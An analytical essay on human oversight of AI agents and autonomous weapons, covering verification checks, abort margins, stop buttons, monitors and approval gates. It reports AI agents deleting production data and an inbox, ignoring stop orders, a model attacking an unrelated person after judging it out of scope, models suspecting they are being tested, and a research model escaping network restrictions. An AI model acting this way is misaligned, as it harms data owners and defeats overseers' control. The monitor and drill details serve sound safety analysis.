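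When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, its reply included "I didn't verify" and described guessing that the deletion would affect only staging. The reply fits the sequence of events, but it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion because the model generated it afterwards in answer to a pointed question.

Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token's access. Abdelwahab, responding for Railway, said that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating them did not make that option obvious. A token limited to staging would have blocked the deletion even if the agent had checked nothing. Where a company can restrict access, doing so is therefore often better protection than verification, but it can't help when the agent's job requires access to both the right and the wrong target.

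### When the right answer does not stop the action

A check protects nobody if the agent ignores the result. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a software maintainer who had no connection to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general release models were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

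The institute's researchers then replayed the situation with simulated tools, so that nothing the model did could reach a real person. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that they added to the model's working notes more and more evidence that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. The model did not attack less often, although when asked separately, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. An explicit instruction in the notes not to attack stopped it in most runs, but not all.

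The model could therefore answer the ownership and authorisation questions correctly, but in the replays it did not act on those answers. A test that only asks an agent whether a target is in scope would miss this. An assessor also needs to watch what the agent does next, and a developer who wants the check to constrain the agent's actions has to enforce it with a technical control outside the model.

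These results come from cybersecurity challenges, where attacking something is the assigned task, so an agent that tidies up servers may behave differently. Several other models showed a smaller gap between answers and actions. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often in a wider set of simulated scenarios, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

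### Two checks and one shared mistake

An agent that always obeys its checks will still make errors if the checks are unreliable, and rare targets make this worse than you would expect from the accuracy figures. Suppose 400 of a company's 10,000 servers are unused. A classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, marks a server as unused if nobody has logged in for 90 days. It has 95 per cent sensitivity, so it finds 380 of the 400 unused servers. It has 98 per cent specificity, so it wrongly marks 192 (2 per cent) of the 9,600 servers in use.

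The agent now has a list of 572 servers to delete, but about a third of them are in use, perhaps running a nightly job that needs no login. If only 40 servers were unused, the same classifier would find 38 of them and wrongly mark 199 that are in use, so 84 per cent of the list would be wrong.

Suppose the agent also checks network traffic before each deletion, and this check passes 95 per cent of the unused servers and 10 per cent of those in use. If its errors are independent of the classifier's, 361 unused servers and about 19 servers in use pass both. The agent deletes about 380 servers, and 5 per cent of those deletions are mistakes. The company also keeps paying for 39 unused servers that the classifier or the traffic check wrongly classed as in use.

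This result depends heavily on the check being independent. Suppose half of the 192 wrongly marked servers sit in an older part of the network that the traffic monitor does not cover. Those 96 would all appear idle and pass the check, along with about 10 of the other 96. If the check were another program reading the same login records, all 192 could pass.

| Checks before deletion | Unused servers deleted | Servers in use deleted | Share of deletions that are wrong |
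|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 380 | 192 | 34% |
| Classifier and independent check | 361 | About 19 | 5% |
| Classifier and check, half of the mistakes shared | 361 | About 106 | 23% |
| Classifier and check, all mistakes shared | 361 | 192 | 35% |

When every mistake is shared, the extra check is slightly worse than no extra check, because it blocks 19 correct deletions and no wrong ones. The company may still feel safer for having it. AI safety researchers face the same difficulty when they combine several imperfect safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) frames it as a choice between independent mechanisms and shared failures.

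An agent that reviews its own decision is especially likely to repeat the original mistake. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the target was real, every clearly invalid reason they found in the answers supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, and therefore supported continuing. Repeating such a review ten times would add little if every review had that same bias.

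Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a two-person version of this check for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd and matches it to a database. The organisation using the system may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Like Article 57 for attacks, the article puts a condition on acting and does not change the system's classification. It is stricter than Article 57 in that it sets a minimum number of people, while Article 57 requires whatever verification is feasible.

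Like the Lieber Institute article, the rule concerns the particular match. Two people must confirm each identification, and approving the watch list in advance is not enough. The rule does not cover systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan at an office door. EU or national law can also lift the two-person requirement where it considers the requirement disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, areas in which a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

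The Act does not specify what evidence the two people must examine. Its preamble allows one of them to be the system's operator and suggests that logging their separate confirmations could be enough. If both study the same blurred still from the same camera, they may well make the same mistake, much as anyone who relied on the old intelligence file at Minab would have seen a military site. A second camera angle or an identity document would make the second confirmation more reliable.

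How many errors are acceptable depends on what the action would destroy. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue against a single fixed threshold for the certainty needed for an attack. The same reasoning applies to deleting servers. A company might accept 19 wrong deletions if it can restore every machine from a backup, but not even one if the machine holds the only copy of its customers' records.

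## The time available to stop an action

If the maintenance agent's checks fail to catch that it has chosen the wrong server, someone can still prevent the loss by noticing and stopping the deletion. The American directive relies on the same kind of intervention for operator-supervised autonomous weapons, whose operators must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That phrase sets a deadline but doesn't specify a time or how much damage is unacceptable, and even a single missile fired at the wrong aircraft may be too much.

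### An override does not change the class

The Department of Defense classes these weapons as autonomous even though an operator can override them. An override button does not change what the weapon does when nobody presses it. If the button affected the classification, a manufacturer could make any weapon semi-autonomous by adding an off-switch. Feng and colleagues likewise can classify an AI agent as L5, their highest level, even though its user has an emergency off-switch.

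In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a ten-level scale for dividing work between a person and a computer. The scale, which appeared in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, has a separate level for systems that give the person time to veto an action. At level 5, the computer acts only if the person approves. At level 6, it chooses an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it. At level 7, it acts first and reports afterwards.

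In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens published a widely used revision that gives the person only a "restricted time to veto" at level 6. The maker of a level 7 system could therefore claim level 6 by adding a two-second countdown before each action, although hardly anyone could read the message and respond in that time. The 1978 wording would rule this out, but an assessor would have to decide how much time is "plenty".

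Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz classify a weapon as fully autonomous if a human cannot observe and correct it in time, according to an April 2026 report on human oversight of weapons by the advocacy group ARI. This definition describes the operator's real position better than the directive does. But under it, the same gun could be supervised against a slow drone and fully autonomous against a fast missile, which would make things difficult for officials who have to classify it before it is used.

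### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Operators can set the Patriot, an American air defence missile system, to wait for their approval before each launch or to fire by itself unless they stop it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the battery's own, and the Tornado had not answered an electronic request to identify itself. The battery's crew then launched a missile in self-defence, according to the British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004.

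According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. ARI gives less than ten seconds from detection to impact, citing a 2017 account by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but the board's probably deserves more weight because the board investigated the accident.

The board also found that the crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. On this account, they had some time to wait, and if they had, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

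After the Tornado's loss, the Army had crews keep their launchers on standby so that firing would take an extra deliberate step. On 2 April, a tactical director ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was in automatic mode, the change of status triggered a launch, and the missile killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. ARI quotes Hawley's explanation that the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it in the heat of the moment. The crew could not use the time available to stop the launch because they did not know they had started one.

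The directive now requires controls that clearly show "what actions operators need to perform and which actions the system will perform". A control panel that met this requirement would have shown the director that "ready" would cause the system to fire.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and published its summary in 2005. It found that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

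ARI argues from these cases that people who merely supervise a weapon end up approving whatever it does. The F/A-18 case fits this argument fairly well, but the Tornado case fits it less well because, according to the British findings, a crew decided to fire, a role usually called being "in the loop".

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. It reports that people need at least about three seconds to build minimal awareness of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. One study it cites as evidence tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory. According to the British account, the crew that shot down the Tornado had far more than five seconds, so it is not clear that the rule would have saved the aircraft. The proposal also exempts time-critical defensive systems and lets commanders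 seek waivers. ARI presents the five seconds as a minimum that does not guarantee meaningful oversight.

### Guns that cannot wait

The Phalanx gun on warships leaves even less time. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers the last three kilometres to a ship in about ten seconds. The gun fires up to 75 rounds a second, so if it opens fire on the wrong object and the operator takes two seconds to react, it will already have fired up to 150 rounds.

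In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse enemy radar. The Phalanx on the American frigate Jarrett was in an automatic mode and fired at the cloud. Four rounds hit the Missouri.

The directive exempts such defences from senior review only if humans supervise them, but the exemption covers sudden and massed attacks, which leave supervisors the least time to act. It covers these attacks because the ship could be lost if a person had to approve firing. Most of the useful human control comes earlier, when the crew decide to switch the gun on and keep friendly aircraft out of its way. Once the gun is on, an operator can realistically prevent the next burst but not the first.

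### Calculating the margin

Whether a person can stop an action in time is a matter of subtraction:

margin = time until the effect is irreversible − (time to alert + time to understand + time to decide + time to stop)

The abort window is the time from the start of an action, which is the first chance to notice it, until its effect is irreversible. The margin is the abort window minus the time people and machines take to respond. If the margin is negative, a stop button cannot prevent the effect from becoming irreversible.

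Suppose the maintenance agent orders the deletion of a production server, and the hosting company waits 15 minutes before carrying it out. An alert reaches an engineer after one minute. The engineer takes four minutes to work out what is happening and one minute to decide, and the stop command takes 10 seconds to take effect. With another host, the deletion completes in nine seconds, about as fast as the one at PocketOS.

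| | Delayed deletion | Immediate deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Time until irreversible | 900 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Alert | 60 | 60 |
| Understand | 240 | 240 |
| Decide | 60 | 60 |
| Stop | 10 | 10 |
| Margin | 530 seconds | −361 seconds |

Even if the company's staff halved all four response times, they would take 185 seconds to stop the deletion of the server at the second host, where they have only nine. To protect the server, the company would have to delay the deletion or require approval before it runs.

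Many tasks do damage gradually, so even a late stop can limit the loss. If the agent works through a list and irreversibly deletes one server every 30 seconds, the company loses 12 servers in the 370 seconds the engineer takes to stop it, however long the list is. If the agent deletes one server every ten minutes, starting ten minutes after the alert is triggered, the company loses none. Limiting the loss is closer to the directive's wording, which asks for a stop before damage becomes unacceptable, not before any damage occurs. A company that knows how many servers it would tolerate losing can calculate the fastest rate at which its agent should delete them.

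### One engineer and many alerts

The example assumes that the engineer is free when the alert arrives. Understanding an alert and deciding what to do take five minutes together, so one person can handle at most 12 alerts an hour, and only if each arrives just as the engineer finishes the last one. Real alerts bunch up. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly five minutes, standard queueing theory gives the average wait before the engineer looks at a new one.

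| Alerts per hour | Average wait | Margin for the delayed deletion after an average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 seconds | 480 seconds |
| 6 | 150 seconds | 380 seconds |
| 9 | 450 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 10 | 750 seconds | −220 seconds |
| 12 | Grows without limit | None |

At ten alerts an hour, the engineer is within the limit of 12 but still responds too late on average. Some alerts will wait much longer than the average, and a shared fault makes this worse. If 20 agents misread the same inventory at the same moment, the last alert waits 95 minutes. A saturation attack overwhelms a ship's crew in much the same way, by sending many missiles at once.

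An engineer who can stop an agent in time could therefore lose that ability in practice if the company gives them more agents to watch, even if no agent's software or settings change.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, tried to stop an agent that was deleting her email. The agent, OpenClaw, ran on a Mac mini, and she was messaging it from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and a screenshot of the exchange.

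Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same arrangement had worked on a test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a long session to make room. By Yue's account, the agent lost the instruction to wait at that point.

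In Willison's description of the screenshot, Yue asked what the agent was doing at 6:00 pm, told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and repeated the order in capitals at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, so Yue ran to the Mac mini and ended the processes there. She had noticed the problem and decided what to do within about a minute, so nearly all the delay came from getting the agent to stop.

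OpenClaw did have a stop command. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters told Yue a plain "stop" was hard-coded into the software, but she had used longer phrases. By September, OpenClaw's help page *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* listed 20 English phrases that abort a task, including all three of hers. The exact match suggests that the developers added hers after her post, although the page does not date the entries.

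A user still has to send one of these phrases as a message by itself. By default, any other message sent during a task only steers the agent the next time the model is called. According to the help page, users can end a background process the agent has started by asking the agent to kill it, so this method depends on the program the user is trying to control. Cutting off the agent's access to the mail account from outside would not depend on the agent.

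Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

### Undo and rollback

One command in Yue's screenshot was meant to "trash" old messages, and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days. If the agent used that function, Yue had a month to recover the messages after her three minutes of failed attempts to stop it. An undo function delays the point at which an effect becomes irreversible, often adding far more time than a faster alert or a better stop button would. A 48-hour hold on deletions, like the one Railway introduced, would change the margin in the nine-second example from minus 361 seconds to nearly two days.

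The longer window helps only if someone discovers the mistake before it closes and the recovery works. It also doesn't help if the agent can empty the trash or delete the backups with the same credentials, so a company that wants to rely on undo has to deny the agent those permissions.

Some effects cannot be undone. An agent can delete its copy of an email it has sent, but the recipient may have already read the original. If a password is published, someone may copy it even if the company replaces it a minute later. The effects of most weapons are also irreversible. An operator may be able to divert some missiles in flight but can do nothing after impact. For such actions, a person has to intervene before the agent or weapon acts.

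### OpenAI's 35 seconds

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system that tracks the AI models running in its research and can stop them. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Model output also stops if the system goes down.

To stop a job, monitoring software sends the job's identifier to the central system, and the job's next request for model output is refused, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because a caching layer stores recent permissions for a short time. OpenAI aims to make it immediate.

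In the formula, the 35 seconds covers only the time to stop, because OpenAI starts timing at the decision. Replacing the 10 seconds in the earlier example with 35 would leave a margin of 505 seconds for the delayed deletion and minus 386 seconds for the immediate one. The stop applies to the model's output, so if a model has already started a script on another machine, refusing its next request would not necessarily end the script.

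The other steps can take much longer. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, about 50 times as long as the stop takes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But a run stops if staff cannot clear the flag within that time, whereas a supervised weapon fires if its operator does nothing.

An incident on 20 September shows why the stop needs testing too. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes of a research model getting past its network restrictions, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The alert and acknowledgement took about a tenth of the time between the model getting past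 its restrictions and the manual stop.

### Pausing before anyone has decided

A monitor can also pause an agent first and ask a person afterwards. OpenAI has built one that checks an agent's whole course of action for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's limits, and that can pause the session and alert the user. The time the person needs to understand and decide then no longer counts against the time available. For the delayed deletion, only the 60 seconds to detect the problem and the 10 to stop the agent would count, so the margin would rise from 530 seconds to 830. For the immediate deletion, the margin would still be minus 61 seconds, so the monitor would have to check the command before it ran.

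When a false alarm pauses an agent, useful work stops until someone looks at the alarm. At ten alerts an hour, each paused agent would be idle for an average of 17.5 minutes, including the five minutes the engineer spends on it. Staff who tire of these delays may raise the monitor's threshold or turn the monitor off.

For some civilian agents, as for the Phalanx, waiting can do harm. Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, described to Goldman a system whose agents investigate possible cyberattacks. A wrong decision either blocks real customers or lets an attacker into the network. If such a system paused whenever it was unsure, an attacker could benefit from making it unsure. The owner would have to decide in advance which actions the system may take without waiting, such as locking an account for ten minutes, and make sure staff can reverse them.

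### Testing a stop button

A vendor could easily satisfy a rule that required only a stop button, even if the button didn't reliably stop the agent. The button might just send the agent a message asking it to stop, or it might block new output while scripts that are already running continue. The vendor could also advertise monitoring that alerts people but doesn't stop anything. Anthropic has counted how often users interrupt Claude Code, but such counts don't show whether users interrupted in time.

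Even when a vendor is honest, whether a product has an automatic stop can depend on a technical detail that the customer never sees. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring for developers can block further execution for some types of request, but can only send an alert for others. It does not cover requests made through Chat Completions, an older interface. Two products built on the same model could therefore both be labeled "monitored" when only one has an automatic stop.

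A measured window is harder to fake because an assessor can run a drill. The company sets up a dummy server, and the assessor, without warning the staff on duty, has the agent start to delete it. The assessor records when the command went out, when the alert reached someone and when the agent stopped, then checks whether the server survived. A button that only sends a message would fail this test unless the agent obeyed it in time.

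The company could still influence the result by putting extra staff on duty if it learned the date, choosing a quiet night for the drill, or reporting only the fastest step. Several unannounced drills at the busiest hours would make this harder, especially if the assessor reported the slowest result as well as the average. If the company says that a backup makes the deletion reversible, the assessor can let the dummy server be deleted and time how long the staff take to restore it.

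## Human judgment and approval as a test

When an action is too fast to stop and impossible to undo, a person has to decide before it happens. An approval gate allows for that decision, and can put an agent in a milder class on scales such as Reavis's. But an engineer who takes 20 seconds to approve a list of 400 servers for deletion spends a twentieth of a second on each. A rule that gives credit for human approval therefore needs some way to tell whether the person made a decision or only clicked. Governments and campaigners have proposed three standards for the human role in weapons, and all three leave much of this problem unsolved.

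### Judgment, control or both

The American standard is the directive's requirement that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate clause, in the U.S. Department of Defense summary of the policy, requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care". Neither clause specifies how much judgment or care is appropriate. Because the first clause governs design, a weapon can meet it even if its operator never exercises that judgment.

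Campaigners, the ICRC and many states prefer "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch takes control to include both the judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm, so someone who knows exactly what a weapon is about to hit but cannot stop it is not in control. The organisation wants a treaty that bans weapons without such control. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) told delegates in Geneva in March that people cannot be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without it. The ICRC also used the phrase "meaningful human control" in the headline of its November appeal to states, *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

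The Geneva drafts combined judgement and control. In the December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed for a weapon's use and effects to comply with international law. Unlike the other two phrases, this one came with a list of measures, including limits on targets, time and area. States should also keep each weapon under a responsible chain of command, give operators understandable interfaces and training, and reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In September 2025, delegates were still debating what the phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

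### The argument over "appropriate"

American diplomats argue that no fixed amount of human input could suit every weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) gives the example that a system shooting down drones in a high-threat area may need less real-time input than a loitering munition over a city. A rule that required constant manual control could slow operators' responses to fast threats, and adversaries might not follow it. The United States also holds that the law of war already requires human judgment where it matters most, and that commanders stay accountable however much the machine does.

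Its delegation rejected the term "human control" altogether in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". That standard would be easy to meet, because an operator who sincerely trusts a bad recommendation and approves it in five seconds has acted in good faith.

Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not establish what an appropriate level of judgment is or who determines it. A scenario in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, illustrates the problem. A commander receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI model, with a confidence of 0.94, and has 90 seconds to authorise the strike. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. People the commander has never met spent 16 hours building the intelligence behind the recommendation. Under the directive's wording, 90 seconds could be enough for an appropriate level of judgment, given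 those 16 hours, or far too little, given that the commander can check almost none of that work.

Supporters of the American position can reply that "meaningful" is no clearer. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, it deleted a reference to loss of "control", and an official told a briefing for civil society groups that the word had raised questions about its meaning and how it differed from judgment. The official had a point, since the commander could not use "meaningful human control" to decide whether 90 seconds is enough either.

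The critics' better answer is to attach specific limits to the phrase. Such limits decide more cases than the adjectives do. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the detailed measures in the July draft and to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon finds it, whereas a warship is very unlikely to change in that way. An operator who may launch only against warships therefore has less to judge, and an outsider can check whether the limit was in place.

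States that accepted similar wording still disagreed about its effect. A United Nations transcript shows that, as the talks closed in September, Turkey stated for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. A week later, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

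The American standard has also confused people who work with it. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human to authorise an engagement. CSIS responded that he was "simply wrong".

The Senate committee's defense bill would add some detail. As Liang describes it, weapons would have to allow supervision and intervention, fall back to manual control, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Most of these requirements give an operator the means to exercise judgment. Only the records could help an assessor find out whether the operator exercised it, and they would also need to include what the operator looked at. Another part of the bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human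 judgment," but NOTUS notes that it does not explain what that judgment would look like.

### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call, describing Lavender, an Israeli military system used in Gaza. According to his reporting, Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, with an error rate of about 10 per cent. Under heavy pressure from the number of targets, officers reportedly often spent about 20 seconds on each one before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

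The Israeli army disputes this. It acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. According to The Cove, the army said that its systems aid human analysis without replacing it, and called the published figures "baseless in fact". Outsiders have no approval records to settle the dispute.

If the officers' figures are right, one person at that speed could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. About 3,700 of the names would be wrong. Confirming that the target was a man would catch only the errors in which the person was a woman, however long the check took.

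On either account, people approved the strikes, so a human was in the loop. That is the least autonomous of the three loop categories, and it would also apply if an officer spent a day on each file. The Lieber Institute article, which gives the reported figures without the army's denial, argues that Gaza casts doubt on the American position because flexible judgment can quickly become nominal when operators face too many targets. It acknowledges that Israel's systems and rules of engagement differ markedly from American doctrine.

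The Cove argues that the dispute over whether officers took 20 seconds or 200 makes little difference, because either the approval procedure was inadequate or the army documented it too poorly to withstand independent review. This understates the importance of time, since an officer can open a file and read some of it in 200 seconds but hardly in 20. The point about documentation is stronger, because an army with good records could use them to rebut the claim that its procedure was inadequate.

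### Why reviewers agree with machines

Time pressure is only part of the explanation. Even when people have time to think, they tend to treat a machine's recommendation as a reason to stop looking for other evidence, and they may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive correct suggestions throughout and 22 to receive suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3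 per cent in the second. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

Physicians whose AI suggestions included errors did clearly worse, despite their training. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because no group worked without AI. Correct suggestions may have helped the other group, so the errors may explain only part of the difference.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook and colleagues, describes an experiment closer to targeting that avoids that difficulty by recording people's judgments before they received the machine's. In a simulated drone task, participants decided whether a briefly shown image was of an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their identification, and their accuracy fell. Recording an operator's first answer lets an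 assessor measure automation bias, though it evidently does not prevent it.

### Permission prompts

Civilian agents prompt users for approval far more often than most weapons do, usually for harmless actions. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its permission prompts. The company warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and cited this as a reason for introducing auto mode.

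The 93 per cent figure is an average over all prompts, so it does not show how often users approved a dangerous command or whether they had read the harmless ones. A user who knows the project well may need only a glance to see that a command is safe.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is a study of how people oversee an AI agent, with 248 participants. The agent handled six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking a flight and making a credit card payment. It drafted a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much users took part in each stage. This could work well when the plan was good and users were involved where necessary during execution. But participants easily misplaced their trust in agents whose plans merely looked plausible. This is a problem for an approval gate, because a language model's plan will usually look plausible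 even when it is wrong.

Companies can make each approval more meaningful by requesting fewer of them. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that sandboxing, which confines an agent to specified files and network connections, had cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in its internal use. With that reduction, a reviewer could spend about six times as long on each prompt in the same total time.

### What an approval rate leaves out

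Suppose the maintenance agent sends an engineer 1,000 requests, of which 10 would do serious harm. The engineer rejects 70 and approves 930, a 93 per cent approval rate like Claude Code's. If the engineer picks the 70 at random, each harmful request has a 7 per cent chance of rejection, so the engineer would catch an average of 10 × 0.07 = 0.7 harmful requests. The chance of catching none is about 48 per cent.

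An attentive engineer might also reject 70 requests, including eight of the harmful ones. An assessor who saw only the approval rate could not tell the two engineers apart.

| Reviewer | Requests rejected | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Rejects 70 at random | 70 | 0.7 on average | 69.3 on average | 93% |
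| Attentive | 70 | 8 | 62 | 93% |
| Perfect | 10 | 10 | 0 | 99% |

The perfect reviewer in the table approves requests more often than the random one. A regulator who treated frequent approval as a sign of carelessness would therefore penalise the best engineer, and a company could satisfy that regulator by telling its staff to reject a few more requests, regardless of merit.

An approval gate by itself shows that the agent waits for approval, but not that a person controls it. With the random reviewer, the gate stops fewer than one harmful request in ten and blocks about 69 useful ones. A scale based on approvals would still put this agent in the same mild class as one with a perfect reviewer.

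### SCHUFA and the nominal decision-maker

European data protection law has a similar problem with people who sign off on a computer's decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In guidelines they endorsed in 2018, European data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let a company escape the rule by paying a clerk to confirm each result. Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

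The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of reasoning to Uber in April 2023. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases of drivers it suspected of fraud before deactivating their accounts. The court was not persuaded that the review had been much more than symbolic.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

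The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not use Article 22 against SCHUFA, and the lender might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. The judges therefore looked at how much the score influenced the outcome. Final approval by a human no longer settles whether Article 22 applies, but the court did not say how strong the score's influence must be, and it left the German court to determine whether national law provided a valid exception.

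In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an assessment by another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people in that position are entitled to an explanation, in terms they can understand, of how the system actually used their data to reach the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The United Kingdom, which has left the EU, used the campaigners' word "meaningful" in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Despite this stricter definition, the Act loosened the restrictions on many automated decisions.

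Under the SCHUFA test, whether the maintenance agent counts as the decision-maker would depend on how strongly the engineer draws on its proposals. If the engineer approves nearly all of them, the agent looks like the real decision-maker, even if the log records human approval. The test would therefore catch the engineer who sends the agent's own list of 400 servers back to it as an instruction. But influence is an imprecise measure of who decides. The perfect reviewer in the table agrees with the agent 99 per cent of the time because the agent is right 99 per cent of the time, and a test based only on agreement would treat that reviewer as someone who approves proposals without judging them.

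### Evidence a classifier could ask for

An assessor needs evidence about the review itself to tell those two people apart. Response time is the easiest to collect, because the software can log when a request appeared and when someone answered it. A two-second approval of a 300-line script is good evidence that nobody read it. An approval after ten minutes is much weaker evidence of a careful review, since the engineer may have been doing something else. Assessors can therefore use a minimum time to rule out some approvals, but not to show that the rest were careful.

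They can also inspect what the gate displays. "Run cleanup script?" gives an engineer almost nothing to judge. A better gate lists the servers, the environment label that the hosting system returns for each, and whether a recent backup exists. At least some of this information should come from outside the agent. Otherwise, the engineer can check only whether the agent's account is consistent. The Cove proposes a script for legal officers whose first question is whether they can identify the target as lawful from evidence they hold independently of the AI. It also suggests that the operator read out the model's name, its confidence and the source of its data, and that the commander acknowledge each before authorising a strike, though this routine could become automatic after many strikes.

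The most informative evidence is how many planted errors a reviewer catches. Airport security already uses this method with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A company could label dummy servers as production machines and mix 20 requests to delete them into the engineer's ordinary queue. An engineer who rejects 7 per cent of requests at random would catch 1.4 on average, and would catch five or more in only about one test in a hundred.

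Beating chance is a low standard, however, because an engineer who catches five of the 20 still lets 15 through. The pass mark should depend on what a missed request would destroy. Assessors would also have to count the harmless requests the engineer blocked, since anyone can catch all 20 by rejecting everything.

A vendor could make the planted requests too obvious or warn the staff, so an outside assessor would have to write the requests, model them on mistakes the agent has made, and send them without notice. For weapons, the test has to take place in a simulator, where operators know that nobody will die and may behave differently from how they do at the end of a long night shift. Armies would still need logs from real operations to compare with the results.

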